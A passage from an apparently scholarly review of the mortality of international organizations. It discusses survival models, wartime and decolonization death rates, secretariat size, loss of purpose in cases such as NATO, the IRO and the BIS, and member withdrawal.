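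She ran the model twice, first counting every kind of death and then treating replaced and merged organizations as survivors. The main results, converted into hazard ratios, are below. Brackets mark ratios that do not differ significantly from 1 at the 5 percent level.

| Comparison | All deaths | Replacement and merger count as survival |
|---|---|---|
| European, against global | 7.2 | (2.3) |
| African, against global | 6.4 | (1.4) |
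| American, against global | 5.9 | (2.2) |
| Intercontinental but not global, against global | 4.8 | (0.9) |
| Security, against economic | (1.3) | 1.8 |
| Social, against economic | (0.7) | 0.5 |
| Technical or scientific, against economic | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Ten more members | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Membership restricted by geography, against open | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Every regional effect loses significance in the second run. The smaller number of deaths does not fully explain this, because the standard errors hardly change while the ratios fall steeply, from 7.2 to 2.3 for Europe and from 6.4 to 1.4 for Africa. Much of the apparent fragility of regional organizations comes from governments reorganizing their cooperation by replacing one body with another.

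The ratio for security organizations instead rises from 1.3 to 1.8 and becomes barely significant (the interval starts at 1.02). Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that a geopolitical shock can remove the whole reason for an alliance, so nobody builds another in its place. A technical body more often dies because it needs reorganizing, and its work still has to be done.

The 7.2 does not measure the full gap between European and global organizations, because the model has a separate variable for who may join. Organizations that restrict membership by geography get a ratio of 0.05, which contradicts the article's text, where open organizations survive better. Regional organizations restrict their membership almost by definition, while 94 of the 110 global ones are open to all states, so the model has few cases for separating the two characteristics. Multiplying 7.2 by 0.05 gives roughly 0.4, which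 would make a regional European body safer than an open global one with the same number of members. If the global body has a hundred more members, which is realistic, the European one is again about nine times as likely to die. In the raw data, 41 percent of regional organizations have died, compared with 28 percent of global ones. The difference is real, but the model cannot reliably divide it between region, openness and size.

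### War and decolonization

Organizations tend to die in bursts. In her follow-up article, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni used an index of how quickly military, industrial and demographic strength shifted among the major states. The index is high around the two world wars and, to a lesser extent, at the end of the Cold War. She herself added the Great Depression and African decolonization to these periods. The rates below are deaths per decade as a percentage of the organizations in existence.

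| Period | Conditions | All | Non-technical | Technical | Under ten years old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1914–1923 | First World War and aftermath | 35 | 46 | 11 | 35 |
| 1929–1938 | Great Depression | 22 | 24 | 29 | 26 |
| 1939–1949 | Second World War and aftermath | 27 | 38 | 16 | 55 |
| 1950–1955 | Calm | 19 | 10 | 4 | 11 |
| 1956–1967 | Decolonization | 19 | 19 | 19 | 16 |
| 1968–1978 | Calm | 8 | 12 | 6 | 15 |
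| 1979–1988 | Calm | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| 1989–1998 | End of the Cold War | 18 | 18 | 9 | 10 |
| 1999–2016 | Calm | 6 | 10 | 3 | – |

The death rate fell from 35 percent around the First World War to 6 percent after 1999, although the ten-year rule for desuetude probably makes the last figure a little low. But the rate was higher in the supposedly calm years from 1950 to 1955 than at the end of the Cold War. The organizations that died in those years were on average 16 years old in 1950, so many of them dated from before the war, and governments may simply have been late in closing them.

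Deaths rose most where upheaval was worst, as one would expect if upheaval kills organizations. This geographic pattern strengthens the evidence from timing, which is weak on its own because many things changed in 1914 and 1939. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 78 percent of European organizations died in the 1930s and 67 percent in the 1940s, against 25 and 29 percent worldwide. In Africa, death rates were highest as colonial rule ended, at 50 percent in the 1950s and 60 percent in the 1960s. Of the 47 organizations that existed in 1914, 16 had died by 1929, including nine of the twelve European ones but only four of the 25 global ones.

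### Technical bodies and the Depression

Most technical organizations survived the wars. Of the 19 that existed in 1914, only two had died by 1929, compared with half of the non-technical organizations. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni gives two reasons. States still need postal links and common measures during war, and these services have little effect on who wins. Technical standards also become harder to abandon as more people adopt them. The International Telecommunication Union has operated since 1865, and four later organizations in its field eventually handed their functions over to it.

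Some organizations that started early still died. An international secretariat founded in 1902 to standardize drug names had only nine members when war broke out in 1914. Travel became difficult, money ran short, and its work soon stopped. Governments took up the subject again between the wars, and after 1948 the World Health Organization did the work intended for the secretariat.

In the Depression, technical bodies died at a rate of 29 percent a decade, their highest rate in any period and higher than the rate for other organizations. At least one number in that row must be wrong, because the overall rate of 22 percent cannot be lower than the rates for both groups. The 22 percent is probably right, since it matches 15 deaths among about 70 organizations. The row for 1950–1955 has a similar problem. The contrast with the wars is large enough that it may well remain after a correction, but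 the 29 percent figure is unreliable.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni thinks an acute lack of funding is a plausible explanation, but leaves it for others to test. Governments can easily save money by cutting a small scientific office, even one that threatens none of them. The explanation is clearer for decolonization, the other period when technical bodies fared badly. Several of those that died had brought colonial powers and former colonies together to collect statistics or do agricultural research, and the new governments may have seen them as tools of foreign influence.

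### Do economic crises kill?

Haftel and Nadel (2024), in *Economic crises and the survival of international organizations*, found that from 1970 to 2014 international organizations were less likely to die when their members were having economic crises. The Depression, by contrast, suggests that hard times are dangerous for international organizations in general. Haftel and Nadel followed 448 organizations, of which 73 died, not counting replacements and mergers. For each organization and year, they counted the currency, banking and sovereign debt crises among its members.

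Organizations whose members suffered more crises were less likely to die. An organization whose members had no crises had an 86 percent chance of reaching the age of 60, compared with 97 percent for one whose members had six or seven a year between them. For organizations with an economic mandate, the chance rose from 70 to 97 percent. Currency crises account for most of the effect, which makes sense because they spread easily between trading partners and give neighbours a reason to act together. Crises had no significant effect on the survival of security, social or technical organizations. Haftel and Nadel had expected this, since such bodies can do little about a falling currency.

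These probabilities exaggerate the effect of any single crisis, because they compare sixty years without a crisis to sixty years with six or seven every year. In about half of the data, an organization's members had no crises. The number of crises also rises with the number of members, and large organizations survive better anyway. Haftel and Nadel control for membership and also try dividing the number of crises by the logarithm of membership. Dividing by the logarithm only partly corrects for size, because an organization with 180 members is 36 times as large as one with five, but the logarithm is only about three times as large. The effect also holds among regional organizations alone, so the largest global bodies cannot be its only source.

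An organization can also count as surviving while it is inactive. Governments left the Central American Common Market and the Andean group idle during the debt crisis of the 1980s and revived both in the 1990s, but neither counts as a death. Economic crises may therefore produce zombies even if they rarely kill organizations.

The death rate was probably higher in the 1930s because the Depression overlapped with German rearmament and Germany's exit from the river commissions, and because few organizations had the job of managing a financial crisis. The figures for 1929–1938 therefore mix economic causes with political ones. The 2008 crisis fell in a period when only 6 percent of organizations died per decade, and it left the International Monetary Fund with more money and more to do.

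### Is youth dangerous?

An organization's chance of surviving to a given age drops quickly over the first three decades, then more slowly, and levels off at about 50 years. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that the advantages Keohane saw in existing institutions build up with age. An older organization may also have been the first in its field, so later ones had to fit in with its rules.

The same pattern could appear even if no organization became safer with age. For example, a group of 100 new organizations might contain 50 fragile ones, each with a 40 percent chance of dying in each decade, and 50 sturdy ones, each with a 5 percent chance. About 22 would die in the first decade. By the start of the fourth, about 11 fragile and 43 sturdy ones would remain, and the group's death rate would have fallen from 22 to 12 percent per decade because most of the fragile ones had already died. The Cox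 model adjusts for characteristics that researchers have measured, but many sources of weakness are not in the data.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also argues that being young is most dangerous for an organization in turbulent times. This claim depends heavily on the Second World War, when 55 percent of organizations under ten years old died, twice the overall rate. Young organizations died at exactly the average rate around the First World War, and at well below it at the end of the Cold War (10 percent against 18). They clearly did worse than average in only three of the nine periods in the table, and one of those was the calm decade after 1968. The organizations that died were younger on average than the survivors in every period, so age does seem to matter.

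### Membership and the problem of reverse causation

A large membership appears to be one of the strongest protections against death in the 2018 model, but this may partly reflect reverse causation, because members may leave an organization that is already failing. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted a dead organization's members at the time of its death, and a living one's in 2015 or the latest year available, so an organization that lost members as it failed would be recorded as small. She warns that effective organizations may attract members while ineffective ones lose them.

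The choice of date causes a second, probably worse problem. There are far more states now than in 1939, so an organization that died then could never have reached the membership of one that is still alive. The organizations that survived both world wars and still exist had about 18 members each in 1914 and about 125 in 2015. In the model, those 107 extra members cut the hazard to about a thirtieth, but most of those members joined after the organizations had survived the dangers the model is meant to explain.

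A fairer test counts members before the danger begins. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni did this for two periods in the follow-up article, and her 2018 figures for the First World War allow the same test for a third.

| Start of period | Average members, organizations that died | Average members, survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 1914 | 7 | 14 |
| 1939 | 20 | 23 |
| 1968 | 8 | 28 |

When membership is counted before the deaths occur, size still matters, but much less consistently. In 1939, the organizations that would die and those that would survive had nearly the same average membership. The averages hide part of the effect, because a few large organizations that died, presumably including the League of Nations, raise the average for that group. Of the organizations with fewer than ten members, 40 percent died between 1939 and 1949, compared with 15 percent of those with more than twenty. In the decade after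 1968, the rates were 15 percent and zero.

There are good reasons to think that size protects an organization. Losing one member does far more damage to a body of three than to a body of 150. A larger membership also brings a bigger budget, and when a quarrel or recession hits one region, members elsewhere still have a reason to carry on. Even so, counting members early does not rule out a common cause. A useful organization will attract members and last, whether or not the members themselves protect it.

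Studies with annual membership figures disagree on whether organizations with more members are less likely to die. Haftel and Nadel find that they are, and that the effect is about as large as that of economic crises. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, find no significant effect, but their data included only 36 deaths.

### Large secretariats

Debre and Dijkstra studied whether the way states design an organization affects how long it lives. They sampled 150 organizations from the Correlates of War list, in proportion to region and policy field. By 2014, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced, nine had been absorbed by another organization and 89 were still alive. They modelled death and replacement separately. In the model of death, a replaced organization leaves the data in the year it was replaced and does not count as dead.

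The size of the secretariat was the one strong predictor of death. For 1815–2014, the coefficient for large organizations, defined as those with more than 50 permanent staff, is −1.460. This gives a hazard ratio of 0.23, so a large organization had less than a quarter of a small one's risk of dying. For 1945–2014, the coefficient is −2.220 and the hazard ratio is 0.11. The confidence interval for the 1945–2014 ratio is wide, from 0.02 to 0.59, but even its upper end means a substantial reduction in risk.

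A large staff is better able to adapt or resist, and it can also help members compromise. When the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency lobbied other governments to pay more and kept operating. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge that the statistics do not establish that large staffs help organizations survive in these ways. Powerful states may both give large staffs to the organizations they care about and keep those organizations alive.

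The staff figures add to the doubt. They come from the last year on record, which for a dead organization may be when people were already leaving. Exact numbers exist for only 100 of the 150 organizations, and most of the gaps are among those that failed. The study coded an organization as small if older sources described it without suggesting a sizable staff, so some large dead organizations may be in the wrong group. A similar gap in the records initially led to the International Refugee Organization being classed as minor.

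Debre and Dijkstra checked for shrinkage in yearbooks from each decade since the 1950s. They found only two organizations whose staff had declined, and most stayed on the same side of the 50-person line. That makes simple reverse causation less likely, at least for organizations with decent records. A weakness that is harder to fix is that only four large organizations in the sample died: the League of Nations, the Rhineland Commission, the Council for Mutual Economic Aid and the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics. The Rhineland body was gone before 1945, so the post-war estimate depends on three deaths at most. Debre and Dijkstra also made sure that the sample included six prominent organizations, among them the United Nations and NATO, all of which were alive in 2014. The link between a large staff and a long life is probably real, and it agrees with Gray's findings on the quality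 of staff, but the evidence is too thin to support a ratio as precise as 0.11.

In the same models, armed conflict between members, falling income and the level of democracy have no significant effect. None of the mortality models discussed here includes a change of executive head or of member government. Debre and Dijkstra go too far in concluding that external pressures explain little. Their ratio for conflict between members after 1945 is 0.95, but the interval runs from 0.34 to 2.65, so the estimate does not rule out that conflict more than doubles the risk. Most of their models also start in 1945 and so leave out nearly all of the two world wars. They also attribute three of the four large deaths to massive outside shocks.

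### Flexible treaties

Debre and Dijkstra coded four kinds of treaty provisions that let an organization adapt: withdrawal or escape clauses, a loosely worded mandate, procedures for amendment or expiry, and majority voting. Together, these had no detectable effect on whether organizations died or were replaced. For death after 1945, the ratio is 1.13, with a very wide margin of error.

Majority voting is a partial exception, because its effect changes with age. In the post-war model with each kind of flexibility entered separately, its coefficient is 6.000 − 2.381 × ln(age). At five years the coefficient is about 2.2, which means that an organization with majority voting has nearly nine times the hazard of one that decides by consensus. The hazards are equal at about twelve years, and at thirty the hazard under majority voting is roughly 0.12 times that under consensus. Perhaps voting coalitions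 need time to settle, after which majority rule prevents deadlock. But these extreme ratios are not very reliable, because only 12 of the 60 organizations with majority voting had died, at an average age of about 15.

The lack of an effect may be due to most treaties following a similar template. Only about a quarter lack rules on amendment or withdrawal, and with so little variation, any benefit from such rules would be hard to detect. The result therefore doesn't show that they are useless.

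Replacement follows a different pattern. Organizations with stronger institutions, such as the means to settle disputes or enforce decisions, were less than a fifth as likely to be replaced at any given time (a hazard ratio of 0.19). Replacement was also more common where members voted differently at the UN. Both results fit the idea that members build a new organization when they cannot agree on how to reform the old one and have not invested too much in it. The sample includes only 16 replacements, so these results are suggestive at best.

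### Crowded fields

Two studies suggest that competition between organizations does not make them more likely to die, although more of them now compete for the same governments' money. Debre and Dijkstra found no effect on death from the number of organizations in the same region and policy field. *Institutional overlap and the survival of intergovernmental organisations* (2024) finds that, among 534 organizations, those whose tasks resembled the tasks of existing bodies were more likely to survive.

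The result holds only where the overlapping organizations share members, and it is strongest where most of the leading powers belong to both. The article's explanation is forum-shopping. A government that belongs to several similar organizations can take each dispute to the one most likely to favour it, so it has a reason to keep them all. Alternatively, states may create many organizations in the fields where they have the most lasting need for cooperation, and that need may keep the organizations alive. Member exits may also contribute to an organization's death, but von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, doubt that the two are generally linked.

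### Scope and centralization

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also expected broad scope and centralization to protect an organization. She reasoned that an organization with a broad scope can move to another task when its first becomes obsolete, and that central machinery for settling disputes, monitoring members and enforcing rules is useful for many purposes. She found little support for either expectation in her own test, which measured scope by the number of policy areas covered and centralization on a scale from 0 to 3.

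| | Died 1939–1949 | Survived 1939–1949 | Died 1968–1978 | Survived 1968–1978 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy areas | 1.89 | 1.96 | 1.44 | 1.30 |
| Centralization | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

In the 1940s the organizations that died were more centralized than the survivors, and after 1968 they covered slightly more policy areas. All the differences are small, and there were only 19 deaths in one period and 16 in the other. The abstract of the published article nevertheless lists weak centralization among the factors that make an organization likely to die. The version in Cambridge University's repository omits centralization and instead lists issues with distributional consequences, which is closer to what Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found.

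General-purpose organizations may lose the advantage of their broad scope because they often commit their members to shared political goals, which makes them vulnerable when politics changes. In the 2018 model, general-purpose organizations have a hazard ratio of 0.44 compared with economic ones, but organizations of medium scope also have a ratio of 0.44 compared with broad ones. Since a general-purpose organization is broad almost by definition, its predicted risk is the same as that of an economic organization of medium scope. Debre and Dijkstra do find that organizations with a single task become more likely to die than general-purpose ones as they age, though the effect is significant in only one of their post-war models.

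Haftel and Nadel find stronger support for centralization. They use a similar scale that also gives a point for having a secretariat, and in their larger sample more independent organizations were clearly less likely to die. They coded each organization as its founders designed it, so later decline cannot have lowered the score. The result could still arise because states give strong powers only to organizations they already intend to keep.

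An organization with strong powers can also become worth fighting over. The European Commission for the Danube could borrow money, and in 1866 it used its tolls as security for bonds that saved it from bankruptcy during the Austro-Prussian War. Its powers and central role did not protect it once Germany, and later the Soviet Union, controlled much of the river and wanted Western states off it.

More data of the same kind will not settle how much design matters, because states choose both the design and the fate of an organization. Recent research has therefore turned to other methods. Dijkstra, von Allwörden and colleagues (2025), in *The Survival of International Organizations*, examine how institutions respond to threats to their existence. Sommerer, Verhaegen and Dijkstra (2026), in *The Effect of Institutional Design on IOs’ Ability to Deal with Challenges*, use a conjoint experiment,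 a survey in which experts judge hypothetical organizations whose features vary at random. Random variation rules out reverse causation, such as a secretariat shrinking because its organization is dying. However, the experiment measures only what experts believe about survival.

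## Loss of purpose

The most obvious reason to close an organization is that its members no longer need it, but the statistical models don't measure need directly. Dijkstra and Debre attribute seven of their 21 major deaths to a lack of demand for cooperation, which covers three situations. The task may be finished, as when the occupation of the Rhineland ended and the Allied commission there had nothing left to supervise. The conditions that led members to create the organization may disappear, as they did for the Cold War alliances. Or the problem may remain, but the members no longer agree that it is worth tackling together, as in the Arab Maghreb Union.

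In all three situations, losing its purpose doesn't determine what happens to an organization, because the members can look for something else for it to do. The World Bank lost its first job, post-war reconstruction, to the Marshall Plan within a few years and later became a development lender.

### Assets for one task and assets for many

In *Institutional Assets and Adaptability*, Wallander (2000) argues that whether an organization finds new work or closes depends partly on what its members have built. The usual explanation is that keeping an institution is easier than building one, but that was presumably also true of the Warsaw Pact, which dissolved anyway. Wallander borrows the idea of asset specificity from economics, meaning the degree to which an investment is useful only for one purpose, place or partner. For example, an American naval base in the Pacific keeps its value only if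 a new threat arises nearby, while an aircraft carrier can go wherever the next problem is, so the base is the more specific asset. People invest in specific assets despite this risk because such assets usually do their own job better.

An organization's assets include its rules and procedures as well as its property. Some are general, such as ways of sharing information and reaching decisions, which every task needs, while others are specific, such as war plans against one enemy. Alliances may also have assets for managing mistrust among their own members, such as a joint command that makes it hard for any of them to prepare for war alone. These assets keep their value when the enemy disappears, because the members are still neighbors.

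Her argument is essentially that members will adapt an old organization to a new problem only if adapting it costs less than building a new one and less than dealing with the problem is worth to them. General assets lower the cost of adapting, while specific assets help only if the new problem resembles the old one. If the members have no other problem that they want to tackle together, adapting is worth nothing to them and no assets will save the organization.

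### The International Refugee Organization

At the end of the Second World War, several million people were outside their own countries. Most soon went home, but many from Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union did not want to. The Soviet government expected all its citizens back, and the United States objected to returning anyone by force. In 1946 governments created the International Refugee Organization, a temporary UN agency, to resettle these people as well as care for them, but the Soviet bloc did not join.

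The International Refugee Organization, which closed in 1952, was very large by the standards of the time. It gave refuge or help with resettlement to 1.5 million people, employed nearly 2,900 international staff in 1949, and had a total budget of about $400 million over less than five years. The United States paid more than half of that.

Dijkstra and Debre explain the closure partly by the kind of assets the organization had. Its refugee camps were in Western Europe, where the number of refugees was falling, and they could not serve refugees in Asia. The organization handed its remaining responsibilities mainly to the host countries: France, Germany, Austria and Italy.

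The camps only partly explain why the International Refugee Organization closed. Its staff had resettled hundreds of thousands of people, and what they knew would have been useful in any refugee crisis, which makes it a fairly general asset by Wallander's definition. But no major funder wanted to use it. The United States was tired of paying, and as the Cold War set in it didn't want to give more work to the UN, where the Soviet Union had a strong position. It could not stop other states from creating the office of the UN High Commissioner for Refugees in 1949, but the new office began with a budget of $300,000 and no UN money for operations. The International Refugee Organization had budgeted $4.8 million for administration and $151 million for operations.

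Its staff did not save it either, and there is little sign that they tried. Everyone had known from the start that the agency was temporary, and its main funder ruled out an extension, so they concentrated on an orderly handover. Their number fell to 1,684 at the end of 1950 and 677 a year later. Dijkstra and Debre rely largely on two accounts from the 1950s here, which may have left out failed lobbying. Still, the case qualifies the finding that large secretariats protect organizations, because a large staff that depends on one government for most of its pay is in a weak position when that government wants to stop funding it.

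The International Refugee Organization had finished most of its task in Europe, but refugees still needed help, and the office of the UN High Commissioner for Refugees soon expanded its work well beyond Europe. The decision not to give the International Refugee Organization another task was political.

### The Cold War alliances

When the Soviet threat faded, many scholars expected NATO to break up. *Is There Life After Victory?*, a mid-1990s essay in *The National Interest*, pointed to earlier coalitions that broke up after winning. The coalition against Imperial Germany was over by 1920, and the Soviet-American partnership of the Second World War lasted only a few months after victory. The essay also conceded that NATO still had its headquarters and all its members. Wartime coalitions are a poor guide to NATO because they had nothing like its permanent staff and peacetime command.

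Wallander derived three predictions for NATO: it would shed assets that were useful only against the Soviet Union, apply its general assets to new problems, and build new activities on its existing tools for managing mistrust among members. She also named findings that would count against her argument, such as evidence that NATO had lasted by adapting its anti-Soviet forces and plans to new uses.

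The record of the 1990s mostly fits. The United States cut its troops in Europe from 325,000 to 100,000, and NATO cut its deployed short-range nuclear weapons by 80 percent. The integrated military command survived and ran the peacekeeping force in Bosnia from 1995. NATO also began joint exercises with its former enemies through the Partnership for Peace programme. For these exercises, it had to share technical standards it had kept secret for forty years, so that one country's fuel hoses would fit another's tanks, for example.

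However, this adaptation took time. The officials Wallander interviewed agreed that in the first years after the Cold War, NATO lasted through inertia and a general feeling that it must not disappear, backed by American determination to stay in Europe. Its assets explain how it became useful again from about 1993, but they don't explain as well why it had survived until then.

Wallander's evidence has other limits. Fifteen of her sixteen interviewees were American officials who had worked on NATO's adaptation and had reason to think well of it. She also classifies the joint command as a general asset partly because it proved useful in Bosnia, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. She acknowledges that a study of one survivor cannot show what happens to organizations without such assets. She answers the objection that American power explains everything by noting that the European Union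 adapted well although the United States was at best indifferent to it. The reply is fair, but it doesn't show whether NATO would have lasted without American support.

The natural comparison is the Warsaw Pact, which she mentions only in passing. It too had a joint command, under Soviet officers, but its members still voted to end the pact in 1991. If a joint command is a general asset, something else must explain the closure, most likely that the members did not want to deal with any new problem alongside Moscow. They still wanted military cooperation. Former members joined a consultative council with NATO in 1991, and Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined the alliance in 1999. In the terms used above, V had dropped to zero for cooperation with the Soviet Union but not for cooperation in general.

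Comecon, the Council for Mutual Economic Aid, ended in the same year despite having a staff of about 2,000. It had coordinated trade among centrally planned economies under Soviet leadership, but its members were abandoning central planning and no longer accepted that leadership. Its procedures were therefore specific in Wallander's sense, and the members had little interest in adapting them.

The Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO), an American-led alliance founded in 1954 to resist communist expansion, is a less clear case of lost purpose. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni attributes its end to the rapprochement between the United States and China, which she says also ended the Asian and Pacific Council, a body founded in 1966 to contain communism. The rapprochement dates from the early 1970s, but SEATO lasted until 1977. By then communist forces had won the war in Vietnam, so the alliance had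 arguably also failed to achieve its purpose. SEATO never had a standing joint command like NATO's, and Wallander would expect an alliance with so little to reuse to close.

### The Bank for International Settlements

The Bank for International Settlements, in Basel, still exists even though it lost its main job soon after it opened. Governments founded it in 1930 to handle Germany's reparations for the First World War. The payments stopped in 1931, and an agreement at Lausanne formally ended them the following year.

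*Are international organizations like the Bank for International Settlements unable to die?* (Bernholz, 2009) describes how the bank got through the 1930s. Its annual net profit fell from 15.2 million Swiss gold francs in 1931–32 to 8.6 million in 1938–39. Management halved administrative costs, cut salaries twice and reduced the staff from 115 to 78. The bank also found new business in storing and trading gold for central banks, so they didn't have to ship it back and forth. Its statutes gave it a second task, cooperation among central banks, and it put more effort into research and statistics that were hard to get elsewhere.

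In 1944 the Bretton Woods conference called for the liquidation of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) "at the earliest possible moment". US Treasury officials believed it had helped Germany during the war and saw it as an obstacle to the planned International Monetary Fund. But abolishing it required a three-quarters majority of its General Meeting, and European central banks wanted to keep it. The Bank of England and others persuaded their finance ministries to delay. In 1947 France, Italy and the Benelux countries chose the BIS to track the payments they owed one another, and in 1948 it agreed to return 3,740 kilograms of gold that Germany had looted. The demand for liquidation then lapsed.

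Bernholz lists eleven things that help international organizations survive, including a broad mandate, independent income, tax-free salaries and meetings that central bankers enjoy attending. He concludes that the Bank for International Settlements had all eleven, so we cannot tell from its history which ones mattered. The bank earned its own income, and the central bankers on its board wanted it to continue, so the hostility of the US Treasury was not enough to close it. The International Refugee Organization had neither advantage, but the two organizations differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only weak evidence that these advantages made the difference.

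The Bank for International Settlements may never have lost the purpose that mattered most to the people running it. Montagu Norman, the governor of the Bank of England, had proposed a private club for central bankers in 1925, five years before the bank opened. According to Bernholz, Norman and his colleagues used the reparations problem as an opportunity to create one. The club continued after the bank's official purpose, handling reparations, ended in 1932.

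### Did the OEEC die?

The Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC) is the hardest case to classify. It had completed its Marshall Plan mission by 1952, according to *After Life* (Patel, 2025), but by then it had also started to work on freer trade, education and development.

A quarrel among its members threatened the existence of the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC). In 1957 six of them agreed to create the European Economic Community, seven others planned a rival free trade area, and the remaining five belonged to neither. The OEEC also dealt with trade, and its members could not agree on what its purpose now was. A British diplomat called its council session of December 1958 "the worst conference I have ever attended".

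In early 1960 a group of four experts worked out a reform. France and the United States, which was not yet a member, wanted all the OEEC's existing decisions to lapse so that the new body would start afresh. Most other governments and the secretariat wanted continuity. The secretariat's legal adviser, Alexander Elkin, argued for keeping the organization's legal personality, its status as a single legal entity with its own property and agreements. His colleagues drew up long lists of what they would have to rebuild after a fresh start. Under the compromise, the organization kept its legal personality, but every old decision needed new approval. The OECD took over on those terms in 1961, with the same headquarters and continuity of staff, and with the United States and Canada as full members.

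The current version of the Correlates of War list codes the OEEC as dead, while an earlier version codes it as replaced. Gray treats its conversion into the OECD as a change within one organization, which fits the legal facts best. Coding it as replaced is defensible, because the membership grew and the OECD relies more on advice and comparison than on binding decisions. Coding it as dead is the hardest to defend. Dijkstra and Debre count the OEEC among their major deaths, although their definition excludes a body that continues under a different name. Removing it reduces the number of major deaths from the 19 left after the earlier corrections to 18.

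The recorded cause of death for the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC), "mandate fulfilled", fits the timing poorly, because the organization finished its first task in 1952 and carried on for nine years. A dispute over trade explains much better why governments remade it when they did.

### Explanation or description

The OEEC case raises a wider problem, which is that loss of purpose cannot explain a closure if the closure is the only evidence for it. Wallander similarly objects to the claim that an institution must have been worth preserving because someone preserved it. Dijkstra and Debre assigned causes of death from historical accounts, most of which were written after the event. At most five of the seven deaths they attribute to lack of demand are valid examples, because the Arab Maghreb Union still has a working office and the OEEC became the OECD.

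One way out is to date the loss of purpose by something other than the closure, and then see what followed.

| Organization | When its first purpose ended or faded | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bank for International Settlements | 1931–32, end of German reparations | Still operating |
| World Bank | From 1948, Marshall Plan took over reconstruction | Still operating |
| OEEC | 1952, original mission complete | Became the OECD in 1961 |
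| International Refugee Organization | Early 1950s, fewer refugees in Western Europe | Closed in 1952 |
| SEATO | Early 1970s, US rapprochement with China | Closed in 1977 |
| Warsaw Pact and Comecon | 1989–91, collapse of Soviet power in Eastern Europe | Closed in 1991 |
| NATO | 1989–91, end of the Soviet threat | Still operating |

Four of these eight organizations closed, the fastest almost immediately and the slowest after about five years. The eight are famous cases rather than a random sample, so the proportion means little, but they do show that an organization can lose its first purpose and carry on for decades. In the four that closed, the most influential members either did not want a new task for the organization or did not want to work with the same partners. This reluctance seems to explain the closures better than the loss of the old task does.

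To test properly whether loss of purpose makes organizations decline or close, a researcher would need a list of all the organizations whose original task had ended, including those that survived. The date each task ended would have to come from the state of the problem, such as how many refugees were still in camps, whether reparations had been paid or how much aid was left to distribute. The researcher would also need to check whether members continued the same cooperation elsewhere, which would mean they had lost faith in the organization rather than in its purpose. Gray's method of tracking meetings and outputs could reveal a decline years before a closure, but the researcher would also have to establish that the staff could still have done the work.

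Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's work on scope and centralization comes closest to a large test of Wallander's idea about general assets, and it found little evidence that either protects an organization. But scope and centralization may be poor measures of general assets. NATO had a fairly narrow mandate, collective defence, yet its most reusable asset was a military headquarters that could plan operations.

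## Withdrawal of members

A government that has lost interest in an organization can leave without persuading the other members to close it. Withdrawal is the formal exit of a member state, and the organization may carry on without it. A state that only threatens to leave is still a member, so it keeps its vote and still owes its contributions. The other members can suspend a state, usually for breaking the organization's rules. The suspended state loses its right to take part but keeps its membership. The Council of the Baltic Sea States suspended Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Expulsion, which is rarer, ends a state's membership against its will. A member can also stay but stop paying, as the United States did at UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, from 2011 until it left in 2018.

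Voluntary and forced withdrawal can overlap. South Africa formally chose to leave the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization in the 1960s, but other African governments had almost forced it out by trying to take away its vote over apartheid.

Most organizations require notice of six months to a year, and a departing state owes its contributions until the notice period ends. Where a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then normally requires twelve months' notice. Governments sometimes change their minds during the notice period. The United States announced in 2018 that it would leave the Universal Postal Union and in 2020 that it would leave the World Health Organization (WHO), but cancelled both withdrawals before they took effect.

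One member's withdrawal rarely ends an organization legally, because the founding treaty stays in force among the remaining parties. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not lapse merely because it has fewer parties than it needed to enter into force, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The exceptions are very small organizations. When Venezuela left the Group of Three, a trade bloc with Colombia and Mexico, in 2006, only two members remained, one short of the minimum. The Central Treaty Organization (CENTO), a Cold War alliance, lost Iran, Pakistan and Turkey in 1979, leaving the United Kingdom as its only member.

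### Why states leave

States withdraw from international organizations three or four times a year in total. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022. The count relies mainly on news archives, since no central register of withdrawals exists, and probably misses some exits from obscure bodies. The annual number has not risen over time, although there are far more organizations to leave than there were a century ago.

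Withdrawals peak during upheavals in international politics. The Axis powers and several other states left global organizations between 1935 and 1940. Between 1949 and 1952, Eastern European governments quit the WHO, UNESCO and others and formed their own regional bodies.

The states most likely to leave are those that are losing power or whose preferences have moved away from the other members'. A declining state has a reason to force a confrontation now, because its bargaining position will be weaker later, while a rising state does better to wait. Most exits are a poor warning of closure, because leavers rarely complain that the organization no longer serves its purpose. They disagree with the majority, which may be content with the organization.

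Most withdrawals are also isolated. Canada left three organizations in the early 2010s to save money, and no wave of withdrawals followed. The UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) is an exception, because eight other states left within five years of the British exit in 2012. The order of events doesn't show whether they followed the United Kingdom's example or had the same complaint.

Nationalism played little part in withdrawals, at least until recently. In tests covering 1975 to 2014, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no link between the two, and many nationalist governments have never left an organization. Those years end before the British vote to leave the European Union and Donald Trump's first term, the two cases that made nationalism look like the obvious explanation. Their later work maintains the conclusion, but so few states leave each year that there are few recent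 cases to test it on.

### Exit as a bargaining tool

Withdrawal is often a late move in a negotiation, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *Exit from International Organizations*. A dissatisfied government first argues, votes and makes deals inside the organization. If that fails, it can threaten to leave, and the other members must then decide whether losing it would be worse than giving way. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, used the threat to win lower postal costs, particularly in relation to China, and then stayed.

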